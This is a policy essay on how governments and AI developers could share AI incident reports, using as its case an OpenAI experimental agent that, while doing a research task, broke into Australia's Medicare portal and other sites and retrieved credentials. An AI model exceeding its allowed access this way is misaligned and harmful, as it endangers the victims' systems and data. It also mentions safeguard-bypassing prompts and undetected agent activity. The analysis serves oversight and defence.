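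AI failures are also harder to reproduce than malware. A malicious file has the same hash everywhere, and an analyst in any country can run it on an isolated computer and watch what it does. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and companies often change or retire their models. To reproduce a failure, an analyst needs the exact version of the model, its settings and hidden instructions, the whole conversation, and a list of the tools the model could use. If an agent broke into a website, the result also depends on the state of the site. Once the owner has repaired it, nobody can repeat the break-in there, even with the same model.

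The contents of a report can also be dangerous. A prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards is like an unpatched software flaw, except that exploiting it takes no technical skill. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that leaked test results could point criminals or rival governments towards research they had not thought promising. Detailed test methods could help them draw dangerous abilities out of other models.

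Finally, some harm builds up without any single event to report. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) call this a "standing condition" in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. In one of their examples, OpenAI found that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That figure doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT had harmed, and no single conversation would count as a serious incident. In another example, the chatbot Grok at its peak produced about 6,700 fake images an hour of people who had not consented. Gomez and colleagues estimate that each image might score only 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, but millions of them together would score 4 or 5.

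### A number that somebody answers

OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in went unread for almost 36 hours, although Services Australia has a 24-hour security operations centre, according to Information Age. If OpenAI had phoned the centre, somebody could have started checking the portal that night.

White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon of OpenAI told parliament the company's staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach "the technical counterparties". He said that in retrospect they should have gone directly to government officials. A directory could settle whom to contact in advance if each entry listed the kinds of event it covers and directed anything involving a break-in to a staffed phone number.

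Cyber contact directories stay useful because bodies such as Trusted Introducer keep checking the entries. Checking a directory of AI developers would take little work because there are so few of them. A good check would also test whether the person who answers can reach someone with the authority to stop an agent or close an account.

Governments and AI developers need each other's contact numbers. An agency that finds an AI agent inside its server at midnight will want the company to switch it off. The UN directory doesn't list companies, so another body would have to keep the developers' numbers. FIRST is a plausible choice because an AI company's security team can already join.

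### Exercises with the developers in the room

A joint exercise can find gaps that a test message would miss. Organisers could base one on the Medicare break-in by sending the same email at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday, then seeing who reads it, whom they call and how long the news takes to reach the minister.

Cyber exercises are useful because the people who practise would also handle the real emergency. In an AI incident, those people would include the developers' staff. If officials from ten countries practised without the developers, they would have to make up the answers to their most important questions, such as whether the same agent had visited other sites.

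Organisers need honest accounts of past failures to write a realistic scenario. Australia published the 18 recommendations from its rapid review of the break-in, but not the findings behind them, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports. The emails tabled in parliament provide some of the missing information.

Most exercises begin when somebody notices the attack, so they don't test detection. If a developer agreed, organisers could plant records of a harmless fake break-in among its test runs without telling the staff who monitor those runs. This would show officials and the company how long such an event can go unnoticed.

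### Labels when the sender is to blame

In cybersecurity, the originator of a report sets its label. The originator is usually a victim or someone helping one, and wants the warning to reach people who can use it. In the Medicare case, however, the originator was the company whose agent had broken in.

A strict reading of the Traffic Light Protocol would let a developer label such a report RED, tell one official, and forbid that official to inform the agency whose server was still open to attack. Most developers would probably not do this, but a scheme should not depend on their goodwill. Governments could agree with developers at the start that a label binds recipients except when they are warning the victim, or anyone else who needs to fix the same vulnerability. The developer could still decide who else learns its name.

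AI incident reports also need limits on how recipients use them, because a competitor could learn from a warning how to build the same dangerous ability. A wider scheme would need a list of permitted purposes, like the Frontier Model Forum's, that a government analyst can remember.

Leaks of AI incident reports would often do more lasting damage than leaks of cyber incident reports. The leaked address of a criminal's server soon loses its value because the criminals move, but a leaked method for bypassing a model's safeguards works until the developer fixes it, and may work indefinitely on downloaded copies. An analyst can cause such a leak by pasting an AMBER report into a commercial chatbot for a summary, because the text goes to the company that runs the chatbot. Teams would need a summarizing tool they control, or a rule against putting these reports into commercial chatbots.

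### Who gets in, and what do they offer?

FIRST can vet newcomers because existing members have often worked with them. AI developers can easily do the same. The Frontier Model Forum's pilot includes only six companies, so their safety staff can all know one another, as the founders of FIRST did.

Membership in cyber sharing networks also depends on reciprocity. If a national team never shares, its peers may stop sending it reports. A government whose country has no AI developer cannot put the same pressure on a company in California, because the company expects little from it in return.

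That government can still contribute evidence, because its hospitals, police and website owners can see harm that never appears in the developer's own records. When harm builds slowly, reports from many countries could reveal a pattern that no single company can see. A scheme that only sent warnings out from developers would miss this evidence.

Admitting more governments could make companies less willing to share information. Thurnherr considers what the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, should share with the rest of the international network of such institutes. If an institute shares a company's secrets too widely, the company may stop volunteering information. This matters most when the institute has no power to demand information or doesn't know what to ask for. A leak in one member country could therefore leave another member's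 institute with less information.

Thurnherr would sort information into tiers by how widely it should be shared. The two institutes would share definitions of an AI incident with the whole network by default. They would decide case by case whether to share a model's test results once it was on the market. They would share detailed reports of cyber-attacks on leading developers, and companies' private information about their models, with trusted allies at most. Thurnherr accepts that these categories are broad and need dividing further.

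The Medicare break-in shows why. A leading developer caused this cyber incident, but a report of it would mainly expose a weakness in Australia's server, and Australia most needed to know. Vetting could follow the same division. Almost any national team could receive the traces left by a runaway agent, while a much smaller group would receive reports on what an unreleased model can do.

### Deadlines for break-ins and for slow harm

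The Medicare case gives good reasons to ask for an early warning and then for corrections. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Less than three weeks later, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI may have learned more by then, or may have used "credentials" differently. An agency that relied only on the email could have left its old keys in place.

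NIS2's reporting deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and a month could also work for AI incidents such as a break-in, a stolen model or a dangerous answer that somebody has noticed. The clock should start when the company has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. If it starts only when the company is sure, the company can postpone the deadline by investigating for longer.

The event also has to meet the law's definition of an incident. Under California's SB 53, a stolen model counts only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage, according to Gomez and colleagues. SB 53 also uses thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Nobody was hurt in the Medicare break-in, so it probably would not have met these thresholds.

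Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach in DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial companies. Its tests include whether a failure affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours, reaches at least two member states or costs more than €100,000. A bank can check most of these on the first day, and an AI developer could check similar ones. However, an incident with few victims may still matter a great deal if the model has helped someone make a weapon.

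None of this helps with harm that develops slowly. If a 24-hour deadline applied whenever a chatbot user became deluded, a large developer would have to report continuously, and nobody would read the reports. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. Developers would measure the rate of a particular harm at regular intervals and report an abnormal change.

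By OpenAI's figures, a rise from 0.07% to 0.08% of weekly users would mean about 70,000 more people. To tell whether such a change was real, a government would need to know how OpenAI had counted, and it would need other companies to count the same thing. OpenAI tracks risk factors for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations. These measures overlap, but they can't be added together.

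### Can a developer report without inviting a fine?

A response team that cannot punish anyone is easier to call. AI companies may soon have more reason to worry about whom they call, at least in Australia, where on 10 November 2026 the government accepted all the recommendations of its rapid review. Bot Mutiny quotes a recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering break-ins by agents and "misaligned behaviour", meaning behaviour the system's developer did not intend. The review also raised options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent an incident.

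The Australian government plans to make AI breach reporting compulsory and create a new regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose "significant penalties". But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date. The government can therefore still decide who receives the first report of an incident.

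A company that must send its first warning to a body that can fine it will probably have its lawyers edit every line, which delays the warning. A response team wants a rough message within hours, with guesses marked as such.

The usual argument for leniency is weaker for AI incidents, though, because the organization reporting one may have caused the harm. A developer whose agent broke into a hospital is more like a factory reporting a chemical spill than a hospital reporting ransomware, and the public may reasonably want it held liable. Complete immunity would also let a careless company escape liability just by reporting the incident.

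A government could legislate so that reporting an incident doesn't add to a developer's liability, as NIS2 does for victims, while still holding the developer responsible for its conduct. The developer would warn the response team first. The regulator would learn that an incident had occurred and could investigate with its own powers, but it couldn't treat the developer's first-day guesses as admissions. Late reporting would carry a separate penalty. This is harder to arrange than a directory because it takes legislation, and developers would have to trust the response team and the regulator to keep their files separate.

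### The Medicare break-in, rerun

The timeline below illustrates how a CERT-style channel might have handled the break-in. The first two dates are real, but the messages and later times are invented. The timeline assumes that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is the listed contact for serious incidents, that its clients include government agencies, and that NIS2's deadlines apply. OpenAI had recorded the case by 12 August, and the timeline assumes it found the break-in at 9 a.m. Australian time that day.

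| When | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal and nobody notices | None |
| 12 August, 9 a.m. | OpenAI's review of old test runs finds the break-in | None |
| 12 August, 3 p.m. | OpenAI phones ASD and sends a warning: its agent ran commands on the portal's server, the flaw may still be open, and it is still checking what the agent took | AMBER, with permission to tell the AI Safety Institute |
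| 12 August, 3.30 p.m. | ASD confirms receipt and phones Services Australia's operations centre | AMBER |
| 13 August | Services Australia takes the reporting page offline, saves its logs and questions OpenAI directly | AMBER |
| 14 August | Services Australia confirms the flaw | AMBER |
| 15 August, by 9 a.m. | OpenAI sends the agent's network addresses, its requests, and a list of the other Australian sites involved | AMBER |
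| 17 August | With OpenAI's agreement, ASD sends the addresses to other national teams so that they can search their logs | GREEN |
| As soon as OpenAI finds out | OpenAI reports that the agent retrieved credentials, and Services Australia replaces them | AMBER |
| By 15 September | OpenAI sends its final report, and both sides publish a summary | AMBER for the report, CLEAR for the summary |

In reality, 15 September was the day ASD first heard of the break-in.

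| Delay | What happened | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's discovery | 54 days | 54 days |
| Discovery to first message | 29 days | 6 hours |
| First message to somebody reading it | Almost 36 hours | Minutes |
| First message to ASD | 5 days | None |
| First message to the AI Safety Institute | 9 days | The same day |
| First message to the agency's first questions for OpenAI | 12 days | 1 day |

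The channel shortens the wait for a first message by about a third, from 83 days to just over 54. Most of that gain comes from the duty to report early, because a directory doesn't make a company contact anyone. The channel saves fewer days inside the Australian government, but it saves them while the flaw is still open and the agency can act on it.

Only closer monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia would have directly shortened the 54 days before discovery. But if a sharing channel had quickly given national teams a description of July's attack on Hugging Face, some agencies might have searched their own logs that month. Even then, the Medicare agent's requests may not have stood out, because it came in through a page meant for the public.

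It would also have been hard to decide how urgently to report the other Australian cases. According to the statement Gibson quotes, agents used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in the state of Victoria. It was unclear how much of that information was meant to be public. Their attempts on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare failed, and the material they did download there appears to have been public. ASD would have wanted to know about all of these cases, but a duty officer who got a midnight call about every failed attempt would soon stop treating such calls as urgent.

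### What would a shared record contain?

STIX records work well for cyber incidents because they mostly contain small, exact pieces of data. A computer can compare hashes, for example, without any analysis of the attack. The same format could carry the addresses and requests that an AI agent left behind. Gekker and colleagues want a clearer list of incident types that separates an AI system's provider, the organisation using it and the target of an attack, since each sees different evidence.

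A model's behaviour needs more explanation. The record sketched below uses the Medicare break-in as an example, and its last column is a judgement about how a developer would probably react.

| Field | Medicare example | Would a developer resist? |
|---|---|---|
| Record number, version and label | Version 3, TLP:AMBER | No |
| Contact available at any hour | OpenAI's security team | No |
| Times of the event, its discovery and the first report | 19 June, 12 August, 10 September | Perhaps, because they reveal delays |
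| Type, and confidence that AI caused it | Break-in by an agent, confirmed | Only if the cause is in dispute |
| Who was affected and how | Services Australia; no evidence of access to medical records | Perhaps |
| Traces that others can search for | Network addresses, times and requests | Not much |
| Model and version | Experimental model, not meant for release | Yes |
| Safeguards and tools | Web access, without the full public safeguards | Yes |
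| Task given to the system | Find spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities | Not much |
| Full prompts and logs | Everything the agent read, wrote and tried | Strongly |
| Cause and repair | Any fault in training; tighter network limits and more monitoring | Strongly, for training details |
| Related cases | Other sites that the agents visited | Perhaps |

The task the AI was given is worth including. From it, a recipient can learn that an ordinary research question led to the break-in, so a search limited to hackers' prompts would have missed it. A developer loses little by sharing the task.

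Full logs are the most useful field for anyone trying to reproduce the failure, and the one a developer would most resist sharing. They could reveal how an unreleased model works, contain other people's data, show readers how to repeat the attack, and be used as evidence in court. Some of these objections are self-serving, but the risk of repeat attacks is real.

One way around this is to send every recipient the short record and leave the logs with the developer. A government institute in the developer's country could inspect the logs there, try to reproduce the failure and add the result to the record, such as "the institute reproduced the failure in 4 of 20 attempts". Foreign recipients would have to trust a check they can't repeat, as with an intelligence warning that leaves out its source. They might also suspect the institute of being lenient with one of its country's most valuable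 companies. In the most serious cases, an institute from an allied country could also take part.

### Give the job to national CSIRTs or to new AI teams?

The best argument for using national CSIRTs is that most states already have one, and many have secure tools, a duty rota and years of contact with foreign counterparts. When an AI agent breaks into a computer, the owner would call the CSIRT anyway, because they may not know at first whether a person or a program did it. Some of the relevant duties may also exist already. White quotes Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, who said that cybersecurity rules apply "right front and center" to what happens at AI companies, and that companies calling for new rules may not realise how far existing ones cover them.

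The main objection is that many AI incidents have nothing to do with computer security. A CSIRT analyst can trace a server, but has no special ability to judge whether a chatbot worsened someone's psychosis or whether a model's chemistry advice would work. Gekker and colleagues add that current cyber channels were not built to collect AI incident reports consistently, remove sensitive details and share the reports among competing developers. Some national teams, including Australia's, are also part of intelligence agencies, and a foreign developer might hesitate to tell such an agency about a new way to make its model attack networks.

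AI teams working alongside the CSIRTs would have the AI knowledge that CSIRTs lack. Their staff could test a model, ask a developer useful follow-up questions and notice when two companies were describing the same problem in different words. Several countries could build such teams from their AI safety institutes, which already work with developers and are in contact with one another through the international network. A civilian AI team might also seem a safer place to send reports about dangerous capabilities.

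The strongest argument against separate teams is that they would divide a small supply of experts and give people one more address to choose from. Few specialists understand both machine learning and cybersecurity, as Gekker and colleagues note, and a national team needs enough of them to cover nights and holidays. A small state like Nauru could not staff another office. OpenAI has already picked the wrong address when there was more than one.

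For sudden incidents, it is better for the national CSIRT to take the call and bring in AI specialists when needed. Callers don't have to remember a new number, and a country without specialists can borrow them from a neighbour or an ally. Australia's rapid review required a similar mix, with both ASD and the AI Safety Institute taking part.

However, the CSIRT should not have to judge every report. Raunak and Cihon distinguish attacks on AI from harm caused by it, which suggests a way to divide the work. The CSIRT would keep any case in which somebody needs to secure a computer, whatever the cause. It would pass cases involving dangerous advice or a stolen model's abilities to the AI team, after helping to contain any theft.

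Reports of slow harm should bypass the CSIRT. A quarterly report on how many chatbot users show signs of mania does not need a duty officer, and health researchers may be better placed than either team to interpret it. Developers could send those figures straight to the AI team, which would compare them across companies and ask foreign counterparts whether they see the same change.
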